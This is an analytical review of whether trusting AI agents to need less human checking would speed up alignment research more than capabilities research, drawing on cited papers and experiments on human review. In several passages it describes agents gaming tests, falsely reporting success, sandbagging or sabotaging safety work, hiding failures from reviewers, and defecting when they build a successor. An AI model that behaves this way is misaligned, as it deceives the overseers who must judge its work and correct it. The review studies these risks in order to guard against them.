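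Mistakes in capabilities research are also easier to recover from. If an agent games its tests or flatters a researcher's favorite theory, a training run may fail, but the team can try again. Carlsmith contrasts this with a flaw in a safety case (the argument that a system is safe enough to use), after which there may be no second attempt. In the rule for skipping checks, the loss from a missed fault, *C*, is far larger for the safety case, so people should keep checking it even when the agent makes few enough mistakes that they would stop checking a training run.

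*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) observes that mainstream AI research shows that a system can do something, while alignment research has to show that nobody can make it do certain things. A training method that helps on average is a success even if it sometimes does nothing. But if a safeguard works 99.9% of the time, a safety researcher needs to understand the 0.1% of cases where it fails, especially if attackers can search for them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* also warns that safety may be harder to speed up because it is harder to measure, and that capabilities could then advance faster than the safeguards they require.

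Another argument for expecting capabilities research to gain more is that alignment research can also reveal how to make AI systems more capable. To steer a system reliably, people may need to understand how it works inside. Some alignment researchers expect to find a mess of accidental and improvised mechanisms, and untangling it would show where the system is inefficient or causes its own errors. People who learned how to steer the system would then also learn how to improve it, and the improvements might come first. A common example is training on human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models do what people want and which also made them far more useful.

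If this is right, some of any speed-up in safety research passes to capabilities research, however each field checks its work. But the effect probably varies a lot between kinds of alignment research. A theory of how models form goals could suggest better designs, whereas a test for whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being evaluated is much less useful to capabilities researchers. The claim that improvements would come first is a forecast about a kind of understanding that hardly exists yet.

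### What trust adds when a score exists

These arguments show that people can already delegate more in capabilities research, but not that greater trust would let them delegate much more than they do now. If an automatic score has replaced most human checking, there is less checking left to remove.

The model of a researcher's output shows the difference between two tasks that would each take a skilled person 4 hours. The researcher can specify either task in 15 minutes, and the agent gets it right 80% of the time. For the first task, a test runs automatically and she spends 5 minutes reading the result, so she gets 9.6 hours of useful work for each hour of her own. If she trusted the agent enough to halve those 5 minutes, she would get 11 hours, a gain of 14%.

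The other task is to work out how a model could deceive the people overseeing it, and checking the agent's answer takes her 4 hours. With the agent, she gets only 0.75 hours of work done per hour, so she would do better without it. If she trusted the agent enough to halve the check, her output would nearly double to 1.4 hours of work per hour, and the agent would be worth using.

But that gain depends on the trust being warranted. A fifth of the agent's work is faulty, and if the shorter check misses half of that, one task in ten puts a fault into later research. If each fault takes up 10 hours, her output drops to 0.98, again slightly less than she would produce without the agent. Trust can help most where checking is slow, but missed faults can cancel the gain.

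Capabilities researchers also still have some checking to do, because agents can cheat on scores. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, cite developers' own tests of two models that newer ones have since replaced. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These were extreme conditions, since an honest agent could only have admitted failure. Still, a researcher who gets a surprisingly good score from such an agent has to find out how the agent got it. If better alignment stopped agents from cheating, it would save her that work.

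A good score also doesn't rule out sabotage, such as a hidden fault in training code that only matters later. Some capabilities research has no quick score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) separates tasks with verifiable answers from open-ended problems within AI research. The reply that trust adds little therefore applies only to the scored part of capabilities research, and how much this limit matters depends on how much of their time researchers spend on the unscored part.

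### Judging the researcher instead of the research

When a piece of work would take too long to check, people often ask whether its source is trustworthy. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating outputs from evaluating the processes that produce them, and shows how the two depend on each other. How much a good-looking output proves depends on what could have produced it. For example, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because he doubts that the suspect could invent so much detail without a slip. The same alibi would prove very little if the suspect were a superintelligence.

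Another of his examples, closer to research, is a manager whose code review may be thorough enough to catch innocent mistakes but not bugs an employee has deliberately hidden. She can still rely on the review if she has good reason to believe the employee isn't hiding anything. People usually have such evidence about colleagues they have worked with for years, but much less about an AI model released last month.

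Carlsmith describes two ways to become confident that an AI is doing its best on work people can't evaluate. One is to study how its behaviour carries over from work they can evaluate. Suppose people can grade physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that an AI trained on both levels would do well on level 3. This method fails if the AI deliberately behaves differently when nobody can grade its work. The other way is to look inside the AI, ideally with a tool that shows what it is trying to do.

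The best reason to expect safety research to gain more from lighter checking is that a reliable tool might save a safety researcher most of a day on a task without a good score, while it would save a capabilities researcher a few minutes on a task with one.

### Scored tasks, normal science and conceptual work

Some safety research is easier to judge than the rest. Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it, and at one end are tasks judged by whether a number improved. Alignment research has some of these, such as reducing how often a model flatters its users or cheats on tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents ten problems of roughly this kind.

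Carlsmith calls the next category normal science. Biologists and physicists ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether an explanation fits the other data, and what it predicts. These judgements are less exact than a score, but researchers keep correcting them through experiments, and mathematicians can check proofs. People have a fairly good record of telling good work from bad in such fields. He puts much of alignment research in this category, along with parts of capabilities research.

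The hardest grade is conceptual research, where experiments and formal proofs help little and people mainly have to think and argue. His standard examples are philosophy and long-range forecasting. In alignment, conceptual work includes identifying ways an AI could become dangerous, criticising plans that nobody can test yet, and judging from many kinds of evidence whether a system is safe. Disagreements in such fields can last indefinitely. The category depends on how people can evaluate the work, not on how much thought went into it. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because people could test its predictions.

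One difficulty with this scheme is that normal science also involves many conceptual judgements. Two laboratories might get answers ten times apart because one isn't measuring what it thinks it is. If an agent suggests this explanation, people can design an experiment to test it. But if an agent reads a paper and reports that no important idea is missing, there may be no experiment to confirm this. Reviewers can verify the problems an agent points out much more easily than they can verify that it has overlooked nothing.

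Greater trust in AI probably saves little checking on scored tasks, in either safety research or other AI research. For normal science, the two fields may gain similar amounts. The potential gain is largest for conceptual work, which makes up more of safety research than of other AI research, but it is also hardest to show that trust is warranted for this work.

### Mistakes that survive review

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't scheming. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps people decide whether the next is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent isn't scheming. The plan can succeed only if the assessment shows a low risk and is correct.

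Safety research involves what some researchers call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, researchers can't put an advanced AI in charge of something dangerous to see whether it misbehaves. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the advanced AI. If AI agents learn to make these judgements from humans, they will learn the flaws as well.

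Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes tend to be ones people miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent gives a file a name that lets the model under test detect that it is being tested for scheming. And future solutions may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

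In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Many 19th-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance, the aether, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes this way, because a company could release a dangerous system based on a wrong assessment before anyone found the error.

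The assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is correct. Suppose people initially think there is a 1 in 5 chance that the next agent is scheming, and then ten studies all give reassuring results. Each study was certain to give that result if the agent isn't scheming, and had an even chance of giving it if the agent is. If the studies are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. But suppose they all rest on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, in which case all ten would have been reassuring whether or not the agent is scheming. The probability is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times higher.

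A hundred more studies with the same assumption would still leave it at about 1 in 41. These invented numbers illustrate why faster research might not produce safer decisions at the same rate. Lighter checking lets people run more studies, but the extra studies may add little if the agents share training data and ways of reasoning, and the studies share methods.

Better alignment alone would not remove these mistakes, because an agent trying its best could still have learned them from its trainers. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many current mistakes are relatively easy to catch, and they don't estimate how many would escape review in future. They suggest measuring this with an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team tries to find them with the help of agents.

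Carlsmith is more optimistic, partly because he aims only for agents that do alignment research as well as the best people, which he expects to be easier to align and evaluate than a superintelligence. Their work could have the same kinds of flaws as the best human work and still be good enough. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether agents' mistakes are harder to find than people's, and whether anyone notices them before acting on the results.

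Scheming would put safety research at a further disadvantage. Carlsmith notes that scheming AIs might make evaluation harder in some fields than in others, or withhold good research they could do. An AI that wanted less oversight could do excellent work on training efficiency while secretly sabotaging work on detecting schemers. Its good record in capabilities research would then be weak evidence of how far to trust it with safety research.

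### When agents vouch for agents

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine is partly circular. People need evidence that an agent is trustworthy before they delegate alignment research to it, but producing much of that evidence would itself be alignment research. If the agent does this research, people have to rely on its work before they know whether it is trustworthy.

If each generation assesses the next, no agent has to vouch for itself, which avoids the most obvious version of this problem. But every assessment depends on the ones before it. If the first agent was wrongly cleared, or made an honest mistake that nobody found, the fault carries over into later assessments. Checking less at each step saves the most time in the kind of work that all later trust depends on.

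A long record of good work does not solve this either. One example in the discussion around *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* is a simulated researcher that intends to complete six-month tasks safely and defect only when it gets the job of creating its successor. Its record on six-month tasks would be perfect. According to the same discussion, people might be able to detect the intention itself, which would be evidence about the process rather than the output.

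Capabilities research is less exposed to this problem. If an agent reports that a new method halves the cost of training, another team can train a model with it and measure the cost. That measurement doesn't depend on whether the agent is trustworthy, as long as somebody else controls it.

Carlsmith sees a way out that starts with the alignment research people can check. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on ways to supervise AI, on how behaviour carries over to new tasks, and on what happens inside models. People would judge these experiments as they judge other science, and use the resulting methods to evaluate conceptual work. If building trustworthy agents first required a lot of conceptual research by AI, "on pain of circularity" that help would have to come from another source. He is cautiously optimistic that building them doesn't require this, though he admits that even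 a safety case for such agents is partly conceptual.

This approach would break the circle only if agents' behaviour on checkable research predicts their behaviour on the rest. Whether it does is one of the judgements that Bowkis and colleagues consider hard to supervise. Still, the approach gives human reviewers a much better use of their time than reading every conceptual argument an agent produces.

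People can also extend trust gradually. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* discusses deferring to AIs on some hard-to-check tasks while people keep doing the work in other areas. Full deference, in which AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors and also make the strategic decisions, would require much more. According to the essay, the AIs must not be scheming, must be good at the key tasks, and must reason well even where feedback is poor. Partial deference could save a lot of checking well before that point, so safety research can gain something before trust is complete.

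Carlsmith suggests that agents could keep working while people review finished work and step in only if they find a problem. Research would then spend less time waiting for checks, though people would spend as many hours on them. This approach suits safety research fairly well when the main danger is acting on a wrong conclusion, because people can finish the review before they decide whether to release a system. It would not prevent harm that an agent does while it is working.

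### Limits outside the agents

Safety research could also gain little from lighter checking because something else holds it back. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the main obstacles to alignment research are structural, and that useful progress depends on building the capacity of institutions. It criticises what it calls the "big" claim about automated alignment research, which is that alignment research is limited mainly by how capable AI is and so will speed up as AI becomes more dangerous. Some forecasters have concluded that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

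Some of that capacity is surely the ability to judge research, and more trustworthy agents would ease that shortage. But a safety team would achieve little more, even if it stopped checking altogether, if it had no access to the models it needs to study or if nobody with authority acted on its findings. Carlsmith's list of practical obstacles supports this. Alignment is a young field with few examples of excellent work to train agents on and few experts to give feedback. Somebody also has to do the dull work of fitting agents to alignment tasks, and companies have obvious reasons to do that for capabilities research first.

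The objection also concerns timing. A company can change a setting and have agents running without approval the same afternoon, but an institute can't hire and train fifty good reviewers in a few months. If a period of very rapid AI progress lasted only a few months, safety research would have to rely largely on the institutions that existed at the start.

### The quantities that decide the comparison

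The arguments come together in a simple calculation. Let the *labour weight* be the exponent on labour in the formula for research progress, so that a weight of 0.5 gives the square root used earlier. Safety research then speeds up more than capabilities research if

> (labour gain in safety research)^(its labour weight) > (labour gain in capabilities research)^(its labour weight)

Suppose that labour has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research, which needs a lot of chips, and 0.8 in safety research, which often needs fewer. If lighter checking doubles the labour in both, capabilities research goes 1.41 times as fast and safety research 1.74 times as fast. But safety researchers may not be able to relax their checks as much. If their labour rises only 1.3-fold, safety research goes 1.23 times as fast and falls behind. Their labour would have to rise 1.54-fold to keep up.

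| Labour weight in capabilities research | Speed-up if its labour doubles | Labour gain safety research needs to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.23 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.54 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 1.83 |

The table keeps the weight in safety research at 0.8. Its top and bottom rows use the ends of the range Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible for algorithmic progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses 0.7 for research in general, because pay makes up about 70% of US spending on research and development. At a weight of 0.3, a small relaxation of safety checks is enough for safety research to keep up with a doubling of capabilities labour, but at 0.7 it would need most of a doubling in its own labour.

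Even that range may be too narrow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses two models to estimate how easily AI companies can substitute research labour for computing power. The two substitute easily for each other in the baseline model, but hardly at all in the model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. If the second model is right, extra labour would do almost nothing for capabilities research without more chips, and safety research would gain more than capabilities research even if its checks were relaxed only slightly.

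The weight of 0.8 for safety research is an assumption, and it would fall if the important experiments became larger. Carlsmith gives the example of standard training methods turning out to produce schemers. Researchers might then have to try many ways of training a model from scratch, which would require many chips. If the weight fell to 0.5, a 1.3-fold labour gain would speed up safety research by a factor of only 1.14.

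The labour gains themselves depend on how much time people spend checking and how much of it they can safely give up. If the hours they save go into running more agents in the same way,

> labour gain = 1 ÷ (1 − share of time spent checking × part of the checking removed)

If researchers in both fields spend 60% of their time checking, capabilities researchers have to cut five-sixths of that checking to double their labour. Safety researchers have to cut a little under two-fifths to get the 1.3-fold gain, and nearly three-fifths to match the speed-up in capabilities research at the original weights.

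Safety research gains more if automatic scores have already cut checking to a quarter of capabilities researchers' time. Removing all of that checking would then raise labour in capabilities research only 1.33-fold and speed up progress by a factor of 1.15, compared with 1.23 for safety research. The modest gain in safety research is the same in both cases, so which field gains more depends on how much checking capabilities researchers still do.

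The calculation assumes that the hours saved in each field stay in that field. A company could instead move people and chips from one field to the other, which could easily matter more than the difference between 1.15 and 1.23.

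## Controlled experiments on human checking of AI work

Whether safety research gains more than capabilities research depends partly on how long people spend checking agents' work and how many faults they would miss if they checked less. Experiments can measure both. Most involve programming, because experimenters can plant a fault in code and see who finds it.

### METR's trials with experienced programmers

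The best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools have improved so much since. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which METR ran with 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20%.

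The researchers labelled what the developers were doing in the usable screen recordings, which covered 44 of the tasks with AI. The developers spent about 9% of their time on these tasks reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and three-quarters of the developers said they read every line. One lost at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the code away and wrote it himself.

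If 9% is typical, checking explains only part of the slowdown, because without it tasks would still have taken about 8% longer than they did without AI (1.19 × 0.91 = 1.08). However, the labels counted testing and debugging separately, and some of that was probably checking too. Developers rejected more than half of the tools' suggestions, so trusting these tools more would mainly have let more bad code through.

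METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Others found it hard to record their time because they did other things while an agent worked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. Since the estimates cover total time, they don't show whether people also needed less time to check the output.

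### Opposite results in office work and social science

A trial at Yale suggests that people can lower the quality of good AI work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks that took 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI, and experienced professionals graded the work out of 7. On analytical tasks, the average grade was 3.52 without AI and 4.34 with it.

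The model people used made no detectable difference to their grades. When the models did the same tasks alone, every tenfold increase in training compute added about half a point to the grade, and the best models averaged more than 6. Yet people using the best models averaged about 4.3, the same as people using much weaker ones. Better models did save people time, about 8% for each year of progress.

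Merali concludes that people improved the work of weaker models but worsened that of stronger ones. But participants chose what to ask a chatbot and how much of its answers to use, rather than reviewing finished drafts, so some may never have seen an answer as good as the model could produce alone. A grade of 5 or more doubled their pay, so they would often have earned more by handing in the best models' complete answers. They must either not have obtained such answers or not have realised how good they were. The trial can't separate these explanations, and only the second is a failure of checking.

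Combining human approval with fixed code reduced critical failures in AI-produced social science research. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested two versions of a system in which AI agents turn a dataset into a complete study, both using Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the first, the agents wrote their own code for the data and statistics and moved between stages without human approval. In the second, fixed code did the calculations, and a person had to approve the research question, the method for establishing cause and effect, and the decision to publish. Three experts, who didn't know which version had produced each study, found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 runs of the second.

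Much of this improvement may have come from the fixed code. To separate the two changes, Zhu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 20 runs in each condition. The table gives the share of runs that failed.

| | No human approval | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write the data code | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed data code | 35% | 20% |

Across both rows, failures fell from 21 of 40 runs without human approval to 13 of 40 with it. That would be a valuable improvement, but with so few runs it could plausibly be due to chance.

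One case shows how human approval could help. The agents tried to measure how a Chinese rural health insurance scheme affected inflammation by comparing people it covered with people in cities. But inflammation trends in the two groups already differed before the scheme began, so the comparison could not isolate the scheme's effect. Early AI drafts played this problem down. The person in charge eventually refused to approve the study.

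The refusal prevented a false claim but didn't produce a sound study. In the main experiment, 35% of the runs with human approval still lacked a credible way to establish cause and effect, but only 16% counted as failures, possibly because a study counted as a failure only if it went forward with a critical defect. The experiment estimates what the checks achieved, but it didn't measure how long people spent on their decisions.

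The results of the two trials are compatible. Merali's best models were much better at the tasks than the participants, so participants' edits could make the output much worse but only slightly better. The social science agents usually failed, so a competent reviewer had many failures to catch. The reviewers also had different powers. The office workers could rewrite everything, whereas the person overseeing the social science agents mainly decided whether to let a study continue. A reviewer with only that choice may wrongly reject good work but can't make it worse by editing it.

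The trials also measured different outcomes. A clumsy edit can lower a report's grade without introducing errors. Vetoes can stop false claims even if the average study gets no better. For research agents that are already better than their supervisors at most of the work, this suggests involving people in a few important decisions instead of having them edit everything. This works only while those people can still recognise a bad study.

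### Checking an agent that is sometimes wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is the experiment that comes closest to varying an agent's trustworthiness. In it, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it had a fault that the automatic checks caught, and in the remaining two it had a fault that they missed. Participants knew from the instructions that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

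Participants found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults with a recorded outcome. In 65 of the 71 cases they went beyond the compulsory automatic checks, but often they only reran an example or asked the agent to look over its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when adding up a customer's bill, but the supplied example still gave the right answer. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the fault, because the total should have been zero.

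| Stage reached | Hidden faults, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Participant did some additional checking | 65 |
| Participant checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the fault | 35 |
| Participant recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Participant fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults without going through all these stages. In five cases, they had the evidence at the fourth stage but misread it.

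On average, participants spent 10.8 minutes on a task when they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the code, so the five-minute difference overstates the time needed to find a fault. Under the rule for skipping checks, faults must be about two and a half times as common, or as harmful, to justify a check that catches 39% of them as to justify a perfect check of the same length.

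The participants' confidence was a poor guide to which work needed rechecking. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

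Detection rates also depended heavily on the fault. Participants dealt with 75% of the faults in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest, so the 39% average is specific to these faults and doesn't measure how well people check AI code in general.

The experiment found no sign that fatigue reduced detection. Participants dealt with 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. They were no more likely to do additional checks, but they got better at recognising faults. But six short tasks are a poor test of fatigue, because someone who supervises agents for a living may review code all day.

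The agent's latest result may have affected how carefully people checked the next one. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, reviewers will be least alert to the rare failures of a very reliable agent, because they will nearly always have just seen it succeed.

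That would make the measured detection rates risky to rely on when faults are rare. Two-thirds of the tasks in the experiment began with faulty code, and by the second half participants had good reason to be suspicious. People supervising an agent that makes one mistake in a hundred tasks might have a detection rate below 39%.

Every participant received the same mix of correct and faulty work. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to good and bad outputs, but doesn't compare supervisors of a trustworthy agent with supervisors of an untrustworthy one.

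### Changing the label instead of the code

Other experimenters changed what reviewers believed about a piece of code without changing the code itself. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, three of them with planted bugs. Random labels described the author as either a junior or a very senior engineer, and as having used AI or not. The seniority label biased reviewers' ratings, while the AI label did not. Because the labels were random and gave no information about the code, this result suggests that reviewers let a source's reputation influence them even when they can inspect the work. It doesn't show that they missed more bugs, since the bias was in their ratings.

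Trust may also change which faults people look for. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, found that reviewers spent longer on code labelled as AI-written but did not scrutinise it differently. In interviews, however, some said they changed what they looked for. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors and more problems of style or consistency, while those who trusted it less expected logic errors that automatic tests might miss. The hidden faults in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks were logic errors of this kind, so trusting reviewers could spend plenty of time on such code and still look for the wrong kind of fault.

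How much people check AI work also depends on how much effort checking takes. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which people relied on AI more when its answers took more effort to check. Making people work on a problem before they saw the AI's answer reduced overreliance, but required more effort from them. Making checking easier may therefore help more, as long as the help doesn't come from the system being checked. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents more efficiently, and no less accurately overall, when they also saw relevant passages or an AI-written explanation. But the explanations made people trust and accept the AI's answers more, and those who did so tended to detect fewer of its errors.

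Observational data from real projects suggest that reviewers are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined proposed changes to open-source AI research software. Another person reviewed about 80% of the changes made without AI, and the rate for changes made with AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. For people operating whole fleets of agents, the rate was below 30%. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46% for other changes.

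People also commented less on code written without AI, which greater trust in AI can't easily explain. Reviewers may have had too much to read, as in the queueing model where busier reviewers check only the riskiest drafts. The code changes may also have become longer, which would reduce comments per line even if reviewers were just as careful.

### How well experts check proofs and papers

People can do much better when finding errors is their whole job. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), 13 judges graded 5,062 AI-written proofs over four weeks, averaging about 15 gradings each per day. The judges had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stages of selection for it. About a tenth of the proofs were graded by two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If the judges made mistakes independently, and equally often on correct and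 faulty proofs, each was wrong about 5% of the time.

Most disagreements arose because one judge overlooked an error. More than half of the proofs were faulty, so if overlooked errors explained every disagreement, each judge would have missed roughly 8% of the faulty proofs. The true figure could be higher, because errors that both judges missed would not cause a disagreement.

Even so, 8% is far below the 61% of hidden faults that the Python programmers failed to fix. The judges were experts who expected many of the proofs to be wrong, and they often had a correct solution to compare with. Partway through, they also began receiving AI-written lists of possible problems, which they said made them faster and better at finding errors. Researchers checking an agent's new work may have the expertise, but they have no correct solution to compare it with.

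Experts agree less about research-level mathematics. In *IMProofBench* (2025), several people independently graded AI answers to 43 questions. Pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% of the time on whether the answer contained incorrect logic. Sometimes graders marked an answer wrong because they did not know that a theorem the AI cited existed. People may therefore reject good AI work as well as accept bad work. A second opinion also helps less if the second reader doesn't know the subject as well as the first.

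Experts can also check less than their judgements suggest. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess AI-written reviews of papers from Nature and its sister journals. One thought an AI's criticism of some code was right but admitted not having read all the code. Another checked a criticism by asking Claude Code. An experiment that records only the expert's verdict would count both as human checks.

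### Measuring how much review an agent needs

A company could measure how much human review an agent needs to meet a fixed standard, rather than how many faults people catch. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes this approach for agents that do business tasks, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports one of its results. Two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

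The first system therefore needed about a third more review, although the two were almost equally reliable. This may be because the second gave better signs of which answers were likely to be wrong, like the agent in the earlier model that flagged its doubtful tasks. Reporting doubts honestly is partly a matter of alignment, so this measure could capture one way alignment reduces the need for checking. But other features of the two systems, rather than honesty, could explain the difference.

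None of these experiments varies alignment alone. They estimate how much effort a check takes or which faults it catches, but the planted bugs resemble honest mistakes rather than sabotage. An agent trying to get a fault past its reviewers could choose a kind they tend to miss, such as the kind that participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed only 8% of the time. Reviewers may therefore catch sabotage much less often than they catch planted bugs.

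Few studies have directly tested how trust affects even ordinary checking. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) reviews earlier research and finds no direct test of whether trust makes people check less in everyday use of chatbots. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Records of real interventions come from more realistic work, but in those records the agents, the tasks and the users' experience all change at once.

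A better test would use two agents that make ordinary mistakes equally often. One would report failed tests and doubtful results, and the other would hide them whenever it expected nobody to look. Researchers would work with one or the other for several weeks, and the experimenters would measure how much checking each group needed to keep missed faults below the same level. If the honest agent's group needed less, the saving would be due to alignment rather than reliability. The researchers would need a way to tell which agent they had, or they would have no good reason to check the honest one less.

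## Experiments that give research tasks to AI agents

How much checking an agent's work needs depends on both how often the agent fails and how many of its failures people catch. Agents fail more often on longer tasks, so several experiments measure how long a task can get before agents fail too often. Other experiments give agents a whole research problem in capabilities or safety and compare the results with what people achieved.

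### Time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* as the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a given rate. If an agent has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to complete about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The agent usually finishes several times faster than the person would.

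Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt them and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task length. An agent then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a curve of this form to the scores:

> chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ 50% horizon)^*s*)

The exponent *s* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success at the 50% horizon is one half for any value of *s*.

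*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. It put OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the 50% horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. But its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a reference page that reproduces METR's data. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April, had a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours and an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours.

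Each pair of figures determines *s*, which is about 0.6 for Opus 4.6 and 0.8 for Mythos Preview. We can then use *s* to extend the curves to stricter success rates. The last column of the table gives the chance that ten results are all correct if their errors are independent.

| Success rate | Task length, Opus 4.6 | Task length, Mythos Preview | Chance that ten results are all correct |
|---|---|---|---|
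| 50% | 12 hours | 17.4 hours | 0.1% |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.1 hours | 11% |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.1 hours | 35% |
| 95% | 5 minutes | 27 minutes | 60% |

Suppose a researcher builds a study on ten unchecked results from an AI agent. If each result came from a task at the agent's 50% horizon, the study would almost certainly contain a fault. At the 80% horizon, about nine in ten such studies would. To have a 60% chance of a sound study, she would have to limit Opus 4.6 to tasks of about five minutes. With Mythos Preview, she could use tasks more than five times as long and have the same chance, although its 50% horizon is only 1.45 times as long as Opus 4.6's. The headline 50% horizon can therefore understate progress on work that people leave unchecked.

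The bottom two rows are rough. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so cutting a task from 18 minutes to 5 might hardly help. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

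Using the stricter 80% horizon can also change which agent looks best. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a 50% horizon of 6.4 hours, about half that of Opus 4.6, but its 80% horizon of about 90 minutes was longer than Opus 4.6's. The margins of error on the 80% figures overlap so much that this order could be wrong. Still, a company that used the 50% horizon to choose an agent for unchecked work might choose the less reliable one.

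These success rates are averages, and the risk of failure on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. A team that learned which of its tasks the agent always gets right could leave those tasks unchecked, even ones longer than the 80% horizon.

Success also falls more slowly with task length than it would if each hour carried the same independent risk of error. On METR's curve, Opus 4.6 completes 66% of 4-hour tasks and 56% of 8-hour tasks. If an 8-hour task were two independent 4-hour tasks, it would complete only 43%. But the researcher in the earlier model would gain nothing from longer tasks if her checks still took a quarter of the task length. She would get 2.1 hours of useful work per hour of her time from 4-hour tasks and 2.0 from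 8-hour tasks.

A failure lowers an agent's time horizon by the same amount whether the agent admits it or reports success. If an agent recognised and reported every failure, a researcher could give it tasks at its 50% horizon, discard the roughly half it reported as failures and safely use the rest. Two agents with the same time horizon may therefore need very different amounts of checking, depending on how honestly they report failures.

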